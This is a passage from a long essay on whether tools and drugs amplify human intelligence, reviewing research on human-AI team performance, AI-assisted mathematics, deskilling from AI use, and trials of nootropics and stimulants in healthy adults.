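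In July 2014 the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky played Stockfish 5 with help from Rybka 3, an engine from 2008, and lost. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, he admits that by move 15 he had begun to see that he was mistaken "on practically every count". His judgment did not make up for six years of progress in software, though one game with an old engine is weak evidence about the best possible team. In a 2017 freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, an engine came first and the best human-engine team came third. Kasparov still believed that year that a team with the right operator could beat the best computers. But for games of an hour or two, the human seems to have stopped adding strength between 2008 and 2017.

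One of the last useful jobs for humans in computer-assisted chess was choosing between engines when they disagreed, and a program can now do that too. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that combines up to ten decision-making programs, each trained for a different strategy, and switches to another when one gets stuck. It plays better than AlphaZero, the program its makers started from.

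### What 106 experiments found

Chess might be a special case, so it helps to look at other tasks. For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched 5,126 papers for experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 results. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

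On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, so leaving the whole task to the stronger one would have worked better.

Vaccaro and colleagues got very different results depending on which partner was stronger. Where people beat the AI, the team beat both, by 0.46 over the person alone. Where the AI beat people, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from one experiment show the pattern, with the same accuracy for the AI in each:

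| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, and that those who are bad at it override good advice and accept bad advice. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

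The results behind these averages vary widely, and most come from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. In creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, teams outperformed the better partner alone by 0.19, though with only 34 results this could be chance. Very few of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job from the start, so some of the losses may come from a poor division of labour that better design could fix.

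The AI systems in these experiments are also old now. If the pattern still holds, better AI will have moved many tasks from the group where human-AI teams did best to the group where adding a human made the results worse.

The most important limitation for Sandberg's argument is that Vaccaro and colleagues could only include tasks that the AI can do alone. This excludes most of the tools Sandberg was talking about. A sheet of paper or the Remembrance Agent, for example, cannot write an article by itself. A person using such a tool always does better than the tool alone, so the only open question is whether the person does better with the tool than without it.

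This suggests distinguishing amplification from replacement by comparing the performance of the person alone (*H*), the machine alone (*M*) and the team (*T*). Effective intelligence in Sandberg's sense rises whenever *T* is greater than *H*, but the person contributes to the result only if *T* is also greater than *M*. With the hotel reviews, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the AI alone would have been another four points more accurate. A person's effective intelligence can therefore keep rising after they have stopped contributing, and Sandberg's measure would not show that they had stopped.

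### A proof that its discoverer had not mastered

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's frank account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the matching situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "began to leave me in awe", and it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

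His account covers 6 October to 16 November, so the balance shifted within a single project of about six weeks. The later part of the proof depends on an area of number theory in which Alpöge says he has little mastery. He announced the result before learning much of the mathematics around it.

Sandberg had written that he didn't need to understand how his subsystems did their work, and here a mathematician was in that position with the most famous problem in his field. This was acceptable because a second black box could check the proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four separate machine checks of all the code finished without errors by the next day. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI systems.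 Its second version was 265 pages long and still lacked readable proofs of thirteen necessary steps. Mathematicians therefore knew that the theorem was true before they could follow the whole argument. Few other kinds of work have a checker as reliable as Lean, so users of other black boxes are usually more exposed to mistakes they can't see.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that the proof needed extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician and that current AI could not have found it alone. In the terms above, he claims that *T* was much greater than *M*. He may be right, and Alpöge's account of the early stages supports him. But nobody knows what *M* was, because finding out would take a comparable attempt by Claude without Alpöge, and a clean test is difficult now that the proof is public. *T* also seems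 to have been much greater than *H*, since Alpöge had planned as a student to wait decades before taking on the problem.

Both could be true of the project as a whole but false of its last stretch, where Alpöge's own description reads more like watching the work than directing it.

Alpöge did still choose the problem. Sandberg's undated essay *Wisdom in Transhumanism* defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and wisdom as the ability to determine which problems should be solved. Chess leaves no room for wisdom in this sense, because the rules fix the goal, so it is probably a harsher case for the human partner than research or business. Still, choosing the goal isn't enough to make someone effectively more intelligent in any interesting sense, just as a person who hires a good architect gets the house they wanted but becomes no better at designing houses.

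A more demanding test is whether the result gets worse when someone else uses the same tool. In the freestyle chess tournaments of 2005, the operator mattered a lot, so the computers were amplifying their operators. With a modern engine at ordinary speeds, the operator hardly matters. Alpöge probably passes this test for October 2026, since very few people could have picked the right simplified setting to start from, but it's much less obvious that he passes for mid-November.

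## Does a person still need native intelligence to learn and use an amplifier?

Guru George agreed with everything in Sandberg's message about effective intelligence, but pointed out that people need a good deal of native intelligence to learn amplification systems, "not to mention *use* them intelligently". The reply ended, "We still need our smart drugs (or neurosurgery or whatever)!"

Sandberg agreed that most such systems were "awfully hard to learn", and suggested that this is why people go to schools and universities. But he thought much could be done about it, because the study of how people interact with computers was still young and there was definite pressure to make cognitive tools simpler.

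Sandberg's reply answers only half of the objection, because it doesn't mention using the tools intelligently. A simpler share-trading program lets more people buy shares, but some will lose money faster because it doesn't help them pick good ones.

He was largely right about learning. In 1997 someone who wanted a computer to solve an integral had to learn the notation of a mathematics program, but today they can ask a chatbot in ordinary sentences. It is still hard to know what to ask and whether to believe the answer.

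Eight days before this exchange, Lee Daniel Crocker (1997) had raised a related problem in *ExI*, in reply to Yudkowsky's complaint that Extropians seldom wanted better minds. He gave the example of an Intel processor that made errors in division. The faster a flawed chip runs, the faster it produces wrong answers. He compared capability without control to "a rocket-propelled car without a steering wheel". He thought "debugging" a mind, by which he meant philosophy and epistemology (the study of how people know things), was at least as important as making it more intelligent.

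Crocker's point counts against Guru George's remedy as well as Sandberg's tools. A drug that speeds up someone's thinking without correcting their bad habits will also speed up their mistakes. Guru George's conclusion follows only if using tools well depends on native intelligence more than on habits or training that anyone could pick up, and if drugs or surgery can raise that intelligence. In 1997 there was little evidence about how people of different ability use a powerful general-purpose tool, but there is now quite a lot.

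### An example with two users

How much native ability matters depends on what the tool does with it. Suppose, for illustration, that two people have abilities of 1 and 2 on a made-up scale.

| Tool | Weaker user | Stronger user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Adds 3 to the user's ability | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Multiplies the user's ability by 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Does the work alone at level 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

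With the tool that adds, the stronger user is still ahead by 1, but the lead shrinks from 100% to 25%. A good reference book might work like this. With the tool that multiplies, the stronger user remains twice as good and the gap triples, so raising native ability is worth three times as much as before. Guru George's argument is strongest in this case. With the tool that does the work alone, native ability no longer affects the result. Sandberg's mathematics program is close to this case, since it gives everyone the same integral.

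None of these tools can leave anyone worse off, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that a tool's advice is worth +3 half the time and −3 the other half. A stronger user who recognises and ignores the bad advice averages 3.5. A weaker user who accepts everything averages 1, the same as without the tool. If slightly more of the advice were bad, using the tool would leave the weaker user worse off. Sandberg's reply left out this situation.

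### Who gains from AI tools

Most studies of AI tools compare people by job performance, experience or education rather than measuring native intelligence. These measures are related to intelligence but also reflect training, money and luck. The studies can still help identify which row of the table a tool belongs in.

In early field research, the weakest workers gained most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more, while experienced agents hardly changed. In the 2025 journal version, which covers 5,172 agents, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average gain at 15% and found that the most skilled agents worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell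 slightly. They attribute this pattern to the assistant passing on the practices of the best agents, who already used them and so had little to gain.

Research with small businesses in Kenya had a very different result. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave randomly chosen entrepreneurs a business adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-4. They could not detect an average effect on revenues and profits. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, and those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The two groups differed in which advice they chose to follow, though they did not seem to differ in the questions they asked or the advice they got.

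This looks like a failure to use an amplifier intelligently, even though anyone could operate the tool. The successful entrepreneurs weren't necessarily more intelligent, though. They may have known their markets better, or had enough money to carry out the good suggestions.

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials, offers an explanation for the split. AI narrows gaps between users when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack, or when it works on tasks where its output is reliably good. It widens them, or does harm, when the user has to decide what to accept. The paper cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that found both patterns in the same group of management consultants. Weaker consultants gained more than stronger ones on tasks within the AI's abilities, but on a task outside them, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the correct answer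 than those without it.

The explanation fits most of the evidence, but not all of it. In an experiment that Alibaba ran early in 2024, users could also decide what to accept, yet the gap narrowed. The company randomly gave about half of 5,940 new customer-service agents an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send, edit or ignore each suggestion. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, sorted the agents into fifths by their earlier customer ratings. Access to the assistant raised the ratings of the lowest fifth by about 0.81 points on a five-point scale and lowered those of the top fifth by about 0.28. The average effect across all agents was only 0.042 points, so the direction of these changes is probably more reliable than their size.

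The results probably differed from those in Kenya because the problems were of a different kind. A refund request has a standard procedure, and a poor suggestion does little harm. But running a business is open-ended, and an entrepreneur may not find out for months that advice was bad.

The losses among the best agents are harder to fit into the table, because these agents used the assistant least. Ni and colleagues think it disrupted a routine that already worked. Each agent handled several chats at once, and when top agents used the assistant, they spent about 27% longer away from each customer and took longer to reply. More of their customers came back with the same problem within ten minutes. An amplifier can therefore hurt a skilled person's performance without giving bad advice.

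#### An experiment with education

Hiring removes much of the variation in ability within a single company. To avoid this problem, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 adults across Argentina through survey companies. Each participant got an e-mail from an imaginary boss about a business problem, studied several sources of information and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

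Without AI, people with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than people with less. The AI assistant raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, narrowing the gap to 0.139. A tool that added the same amount to everyone's score would have left the gap unchanged, and one that multiplied everyone's score would have widened it. This tool was much closer to one that does the work by itself, and participants who relied on it heavily did well even if they put in little effort.

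The remaining gap seems to come partly from how people used the assistant. Cruces and colleagues read the chat logs and found that more educated participants wrote more detailed requests and organised the work better. So education still helped people use the tool, but it mattered far less than when they did the task unaided.

Studies of software developers disagree about whether AI helps more or less experienced people most. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average and less experienced developers gained more. They also cite a study by Daniotti and colleagues of more than 160,000 developers, in which the gains went mainly to the experienced ones. The results may differ because of the study designs or the tools, and who gains more could also change as AI improves. In an economic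 model by Benzell and Myers, which Cruces and colleagues discuss, AI can widen inequality at one level of capability and narrow it at another. In the table's terms, a tool can multiply its user's ability while it still needs direction, and later do the same work alone.

### Knowing when the tool is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, come closest to testing Guru George's claim because they measured intelligence. They gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. The three experiments had more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026).

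People chose to consult the AI on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Consulting it also made them more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people were paid for correct answers and told how they were doing.

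Participants surrendered more if they had lower fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems), trusted AI more, or had a lower "need for cognition", meaning that they were less inclined to seek out and enjoy hard thinking. These results are good evidence for Guru George's view that native intelligence helps people use an amplifier sensibly. But they also support Crocker, because trust and a liking for hard thought are closer to habits than to brainpower, and a drug that raised fluid intelligence might not change them.

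The harm from poor judgment about an AI's answers depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that people rely on the AI to the same extent whatever its record. If it is right on a share *p* of the questions, the figures from the first experiment imply an average change in accuracy of 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) percentage points, which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.375. People would therefore gain on average from an AI that is right on only half of the questions, even though they accept many of its wrong answers. As AI becomes more reliable, poor judgment about it reduces accuracy less on average, but the remaining mistakes may well be harder to notice.

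#### Ability or calibration?

Knowing one's own limits may matter as much as ability. In a controlled experiment described in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin and colleagues found that AI helped people of low ability more than people of high ability. Among people of equal ability, AI gave more help to those who judged their own ability accurately. The biggest gains went to people who were bad at the task and knew it. The researchers estimate that if everyone judged their own ability correctly, AI would reduce inequality in performance by nearly twice as much as it already does.

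That is close to what Crocker meant by debugging. A person can learn that they are bad at something without becoming more intelligent, and knowing this makes the tool more valuable to them.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, also found that general ability did not predict who benefited. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model. The students with ChatGPT did better on average in a final exam. Their gains were predicted by their skill at getting useful answers out of the model, filtering them and checking them, and not by their grades or prior knowledge. Students with little of this skill gained little or even did worse.

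This evidence is limited. Engineering students at one university vary much less than the general population, so grades were less likely to predict anything. Anand and Idan's survey also relied on the students' ratings of their own skill with language models, and such ratings are often inaccurate.

*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports a different result from a similar experiment on 318 university students of more varied backgrounds. Those with stronger prior knowledge or from higher-ranked universities were more likely to use AI actively and critically, and they tended to benefit more. The two results are compatible if the benefit comes mainly from critical habits, which good students are more likely to have. In that case, teaching the habits could be a cheaper remedy than a smart drug. Anand and Idan have some support for this,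 because giving beginners a map of the main topics and the order in which to study them made the results less uneven.

Experience on the job doesn't guarantee good judgment of AI advice either. At Alibaba, Ni and colleagues compared the AI's diagnosis with the problem the agent finally recorded. The best agents used the AI's suggestions in 19.7% of chats where the two matched and 15.5% where they didn't. The weakest agents used them in 40.4% and 37.0%. Because these differences are about equal in percentage points, Ni and colleagues see no evidence that top agents were better at spotting errors. But the best agents used suggestions about a fifth less often when the diagnosis didn't match, compared with about a twelfth less for the weakest, so the best agents may have been somewhat more selective.

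#### Could a better interface help?

Sandberg could have extended his answer about interfaces to judgment, and recent work suggests he would have been partly right. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares ways of helping people check an AI's answers against a source document. Finding relevant information for the user often helps, because the user still makes the decision. But when a language model also recommended a verdict on the answer, people accepted more answers and missed more errors, though they did not report trusting its explanations more than the other aids.

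People would most want help with more complex answers, such as lists and summaries, but both kinds of aid led to slightly lower accuracy on these than the document alone.

### When the amplifier stops people from learning

Guru George treated native intelligence as something a person brings to the tool. But people also bring learned skills, and using the tool can interfere with learning them. If people need these skills to check the tool's output, Sandberg's simpler interfaces could make judicious use harder.

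In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full, correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some participants spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant.

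The groups differed most on debugging questions, which test whether a person can see that code is wrong and work out why. People who supervise AI-written code need that skill more than the ability to write code from memory. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

How people used the assistant also mattered. Shen and Tamkin watched all the screen recordings and sorted them into six patterns. Participants who asked about concepts, asked for explanations along with the code, or had the AI write code and then made sure they understood it averaged between 65% and 86%. Those who left the work or the debugging to the AI averaged between 24% and 39%. Only about 26 people used the AI at all, so each pattern includes only a handful of people, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

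#### Ten minutes of fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger experiments, with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant that already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and get the correct result. Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of them and the control group 74%.

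That comparison was flawed. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this test by copying from the AI. When the researchers repeated the experiment and tested people before anyone got access to AI, the difference shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still statistically significant. The AI group had also skipped more problems in the first experiment, but in the repeat that difference was small enough to be chance.

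The losses in the second experiment were concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers, who made up 61% of the AI group:

| Use of AI in the practice problems | Later problems solved without AI |
|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarifications | 76% |
| Had AI but said they didn't use it | 89% |
| Control group, no AI | 77% |

These groups had scored about the same on the test beforehand. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it may just have been the most determined.

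The experiments show that an easy tool takes away practice unless the user deliberately keeps some. They don't show that ten or fifteen minutes with a chatbot damaged anyone's intelligence. The control group had just practised eleven problems unaided, and many people in the AI group had practised far fewer. Nobody's pay depended on correct answers, and the final test came right after the practice. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which used logic puzzles, similarly found that people used more AI help when it was cheaper, and that those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. Their later performance was more closely related to how much reasoning they still did for themselves than to how often they asked for help.

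#### Do experts lose skills too?

The evidence is weaker for people who are already skilled. The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), looked at doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their hospitals introduced AI assistance, the doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the objections. The study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection rates. The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, though both would be expected to fall if the doctors had lost skill.

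However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that support agents learned from their AI assistant. In the Argentine experiment, participants answered further questions without AI right after the main task. Less educated participants who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher on these questions than those who hadn't. But they fell 0.200 standard deviations behind the more educated AI users, so participants' own abilities mattered again once the tool was gone. The participants who did best on these questions had used the AI heavily and also worked hard on the main task themselves.

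Designers can encourage that combination. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people hand over less of their thinking to an assistant when feedback makes them think about how they are using it. In earlier research, assistants that gave hints instead of answers prevented losses but did not make people better than those who practised without AI. Such designs also go against the demand for simpler tools that Sandberg was counting on, because withholding the answer makes a tool less convenient.

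### Papers that their authors may not understand

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules in response to AI. Its programme committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools have made it significantly easier to generate papers that solve important open problems, or make progress on them, without the authors needing to understand the problem or the reasons for studying it.

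This is evidence against Guru George as far as output is concerned. If someone can get a publishable theorem in a field they don't understand, producing one no longer requires native ability in that field. His point about using tools intelligently holds up better there, because a person who can generate ten papers still has to know which are worth reading. The committee expects many more mediocre papers, because researchers used to hold back their own weak work and newcomers don't know the standards.

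The STOC committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or many more without new rules, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. The public list has 1,665. Nobody knows how many of the authors understand their papers, and established researchers who use AI to work faster must account for some of the growth.

The new rules let authors and reviewers use language models if they disclose it. The committee limits each author to five submissions and makes the papers public under the authors' names, partly so that people will stand behind their work. It also requires a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the results, the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk, which should reflect the authors' own understanding. The committee's concern is partly practical, because people come to a conference to ask questions,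 and an author who can't explain a result probably can't say what to try next.

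## Could drugs make healthy people more intelligent?

Smart drugs had been fashionable in California for years by the time Guru George wrote that people still needed them. *Smart as You Wanna Be* (Greenwald, 1991) described a "Smart Lounge" beneath a San Francisco discotheque, where a 21-year-old who called herself Earth Girl sold bright orange and yellow drinks instead of alcohol. The drinks were called "smart" because they contained choline, a nutrient, and phenylalanine, an amino acid. Keener users also took medicines. Their handbook was *Smart Drugs & Nutrients*, which Ward Dean and John Morgenthaler had published themselves. It sold 40,000 copies in a year.

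Morgenthaler took a handful of pills twice a day. They included piracetam, the best-known nootropic, and Hydergine, a rye-fungus extract that doctors sometimes prescribed for mental decline in old age. Piracetam was not sold in the United States, but people could order it by mail from Europe. Since July 1988 the Food and Drug Administration had let Americans import three months' supply of a medicine for personal use if another country considered it safe. AIDS activists had pressed for this rule to gain access to treatments that might save lives.

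Some promoters claimed that piracetam helps people grasp abstract ideas, or that Hydergine regenerates lost brain cells. One couple who sold their own smart drinks promised to cure writer's block in about an hour. Morgenthaler was more careful, and admitted that he might have become smarter just by growing up and educating himself. But he was sure that he concentrated and remembered better on the drugs, and said he would feel safer flying if air traffic controllers took piracetam.

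Greenwald tried the drugs himself. He took an IQ test, spent four weeks on Hydergine, piracetam and a choline drink, with occasional doses of two other drugs, and took the test again. His score rose by six points, which the psychologist reduced to two after allowing for practice and measurement error. A two-point gain in one person, without a placebo, isn't evidence that the drugs worked. Greenwald noticed subtle improvements in his speech and memory after about two weeks, but thought they had faded by the second test.

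James McGaugh, a memory researcher at the University of California, Irvine, called smart drugs "snake oil". He argued that if piracetam or Hydergine worked, doctors would be prescribing them for Alzheimer's disease, and that testimonials were worthless without an objective test.

### How the drugs might work

Nerve cells signal to each other by releasing chemicals called neurotransmitters. One of these, acetylcholine, is important for memory and attention, and people who lose it remember less well. The body makes acetylcholine from choline, so the drinks' promoters reasoned that more choline would mean more acetylcholine and better thinking.

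The psychiatrist Jared Tinklenberg laughed when he heard this and told Greenwald that most people already have enough choline to make all the acetylcholine their brains need. Filling a half-full petrol tank doesn't make a car go faster. Even if the brain did make more acetylcholine, the harm from too little doesn't show that extra would help.

A drug can also act on acetylcholine more directly. Tacrine, which slows the breakdown of acetylcholine, improved memory in patients with Alzheimer's disease, though it could damage the liver. Sandberg's Transhuman Page of March 2000 described the cholinergic system, the nerve cells that use acetylcholine, as the best understood route to better memory. There was no agreed explanation of how piracetam worked.

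In his Extro 3 talk, Sandberg also discussed memory consolidation, the process that turns a new memory into a lasting one. He drew on a 1995 theory by the psychologists James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly. According to the theory, the brain has two memory stores because a single store that learned very quickly would overwrite what it already knew. The hippocampus and the regions around it learn and forget quickly. They replay recent experiences, possibly during sleep, to the cortex, which learns slowly and keeps memories for decades.

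Emotion may affect how strongly the fast store records an event, which would explain why people remember a shock better than an ordinary lunch. A drug might produce the same effect. Sandberg's web page described one possible sequence, in which excitement raises adrenaline, adrenaline makes the liver release glucose, and the glucose raises acetylcholine around the hippocampus.

A drug of this kind would make more memories last, but it wouldn't make anyone better at reasoning. McGaugh thought healthy people would be foolish to take such a drug even if it worked. The brain normally remembers important events best, and someone who remembered everything equally well would be "carrying around a lot of garbage".

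### What Sandberg and Finney made of the evidence

Sandberg told the conference that many drugs had improved learning or recall in rats, monkeys and people. Most of the human studies were about dementia or ageing, but a few had positive results in healthy young people, and he thought memory drugs probably worked in normal humans. Caffeine, nicotine and stimulants improved attention and reaction time. But he knew of no data showing that any nootropic affected intelligence or creativity, though he didn't rule out finding one that did.

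He was right to be cautious about the studies of patients, because a drug may help a damaged brain by repairing a fault that a healthy brain doesn't have. For example, the psychopharmacologist Keith Conners told Greenwald that severely dyslexic children on piracetam gained about 1.5 years in reading level over one year, against about 0.4 years on a placebo. We can't infer much from this about what piracetam would do for someone who already reads well.

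The bad news was a list of practical problems:

- People respond differently. Studies of piracetam and related drugs contradicted each other, perhaps because the effect depends on the level of steroids in the blood.
- Timing matters. Some drugs work only before learning, and others only at a certain time afterwards.
- The effect of the dose follows an inverted U. Memory improves up to an optimal dose, and beyond that it gets worse.
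- Many nootropics probably have a cost. Caffeine improves attention but makes it harder to deal with contradictory information, and people who learn too well might remember details at the expense of general knowledge.

Yudkowsky's Algernon's Law would predict drawbacks of this last kind. To address them, Sandberg imagined drug use being better tuned, either by an expert who would check each person's brain chemistry and prescribe for particular tasks, or by a wearable computer that would choose the drug and perhaps even inject it.

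Hal Finney had been more dismissive in January of the same year. In *Cognitive Extropians*, Finney (1997) wrote that smart drugs might have some effects, but that in many cases they seemed "to largely increase alertness, just like caffeine". He also distrusted people's reports that they had become more intelligent, because they might always have been very smart. The only really reliable methods he could see were cloning very intelligent people and evolving very intelligent AIs by some adaptive process, neither of which requires understanding how intelligence works. He was much less certain that people could work out how the brain functions and deduce how to improve it, because it might be very difficult for the brain to understand itself that well.

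So neither man thought that existing drugs had been shown to raise general intelligence, the ability that IQ tests try to measure and that affects performance on many kinds of problems. They differed mainly about memory. If Finney was right, a smart drug should do little more than coffee for a healthy person who had slept well.

### What well-rested people gain

In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) pooled 47 studies of healthy adults who were not short of sleep. The studies compared a placebo with a single dose of modafinil (a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy), methylphenidate (Ritalin, a treatment for ADHD) or d-amphetamine. The table gives the average improvements in standard deviations.

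| Drug | All tests | Attention | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 0.12 | No clear effect | 0.28 for updating what one holds in mind; no clear effect on recall |
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | 0.42 for sustained attention; no clear effect on selective attention | 0.43 for recall; no clear effect on updating |
| D-amphetamine | 0.21, but possibly chance | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Methylphenidate also improved people's ability to hold back an automatic response, by 0.27. None of the categories was general intelligence.

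These effects are small. A person at the 50th percentile who improved by 0.12 standard deviations would move to about the 55th. If these had been IQ tests, the gain would be just under two points. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019), which pooled 19 trials, some of them with psychiatric patients, found an average effect of 0.10 standard deviations.

Roberts and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that amphetamine produces no improvement. Its average effect was the same as methylphenidate's, but results varied so much between studies that the true effect could be anything from slight harm to an improvement of nearly half a standard deviation.

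They had also wanted to include piracetam and its relatives, but left them out because they found only one eligible study. They found so few partly because they looked only at the effects of single doses, whereas Morgenthaler had taken his drugs on and off for ten years. Even so, one study is strikingly few for a drug that enthusiasts had been praising three decades earlier.

The real averages may be lower, because another 22 papers lacked the figures needed for the analysis, and many of them had found no effect. But the analysis may also understate what the drugs can do. Where a study tried several doses, Roberts and colleagues used the results from the highest. If Sandberg was right about the inverted U, some of those participants may have taken too much and would have benefited more from a lower dose.

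#### Were the tests too easy?

Ruairidh Battleday and Anna-Katharine Brem reviewed the research on modafinil in 2015 and were more favourable. Their main reason, according to PsyPost's *Modafinil the smart drug leading the charge towards a future of neuroenhancement* (2015), was that healthy people do so well on simple tests without a drug that they have hardly any room to improve. When the reviewers took this into account, the benefits looked stronger and covered attention, learning and memory.

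A test on which most people score 95% can hide a drug's benefit, because it leaves little room for improvement. But when a study reported several versions of a task, Roberts and colleagues used the hardest one, and they still found only a small effect. If easy tests were the main problem, the drugs should help most on really hard problems.

#### Caffeine

Finney's suspicion depends on a comparison with caffeine. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (2020), Repantis, Bovy and colleagues tested caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil. They gave each drug to 16 healthy men, who also took a placebo about a week before or after. Caffeine made the men react faster in a test of sustained attention. Modafinil had no significant effect on any of the tests.

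The review *Caffeine and Cognitive Functions in Sports* likewise reports that caffeine improved athletes' attention but did not clearly improve their reaction time or their ability to hold back responses. The effects are much larger in tired people. Irwin, Khalesi and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of people who had lost sleep and found that caffeine improved their speed on attention tests by 0.86 standard deviations, their accuracy by 0.68, and their executive function, which includes planning and switching between tasks, by 0.35.

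Modern smart-drug mixtures aren't clearly better than coffee either. In a 2026 trial (*Comparable improvements in selective, but not sustained, attention*), caffeine improved accuracy on a demanding test of sustained attention, while a nootropic product with several ingredients did no better than a placebo. The mixture and caffeine improved selective attention by similar amounts.

### Better memory, but the same exam results

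The evidence on memory supports Sandberg more than Finney. Methylphenidate's effect on recall, 0.43, is one of the largest reliable effects in the analysis by Roberts and colleagues. In the trial by Repantis and colleagues, men who took methylphenidate before learning a list of 72 words remembered about 21 of them a day later, compared with 14 after a placebo. Caffeine had no clear effect on this test. *The impact of neuroscience on society*, a review from 2015, notes that amphetamine and methylphenidate mainly help when researchers test memory after a delay. This suggests that they improve consolidation, as Sandberg thought some drugs could.

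Learning a subject is different from learning a list of words. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) of Maastricht University report what they describe as the first experiment on whether methylphenidate improves exam results. They gave 75 students 35 minutes to study four short texts, on subjects such as naval warfare and Viking settlements, and examined them the next day. One group took the drug before studying, one before the exam, and one took only placebos.

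The placebo group averaged 37.8 points out of 72. Those who took methylphenidate before studying averaged 39.4, and those who took it before the exam averaged 40.9. These differences were not statistically significant. The title slightly overstates the result, because the larger difference is about a third of a standard deviation, and groups of about 25 are too small to rule out a benefit of that size. The students also had nothing at stake, and a drug that helps people persist might do more over three weeks of revision than in 35 minutes.

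Researchers have studied general intelligence much less. In the closest test in these trials, used by Repantis and colleagues, the men had to work out which geometrical figure completes a pattern. They got 74% of their answers right on methylphenidate and 68% on the placebo, a difference that could easily be chance with 16 people. Neither of the other drugs had a significant effect. The evidence doesn't rule out an effect of stimulants on reasoning, but nobody has the positive data that Sandberg lacked in 1997.

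### More effort, worse moves

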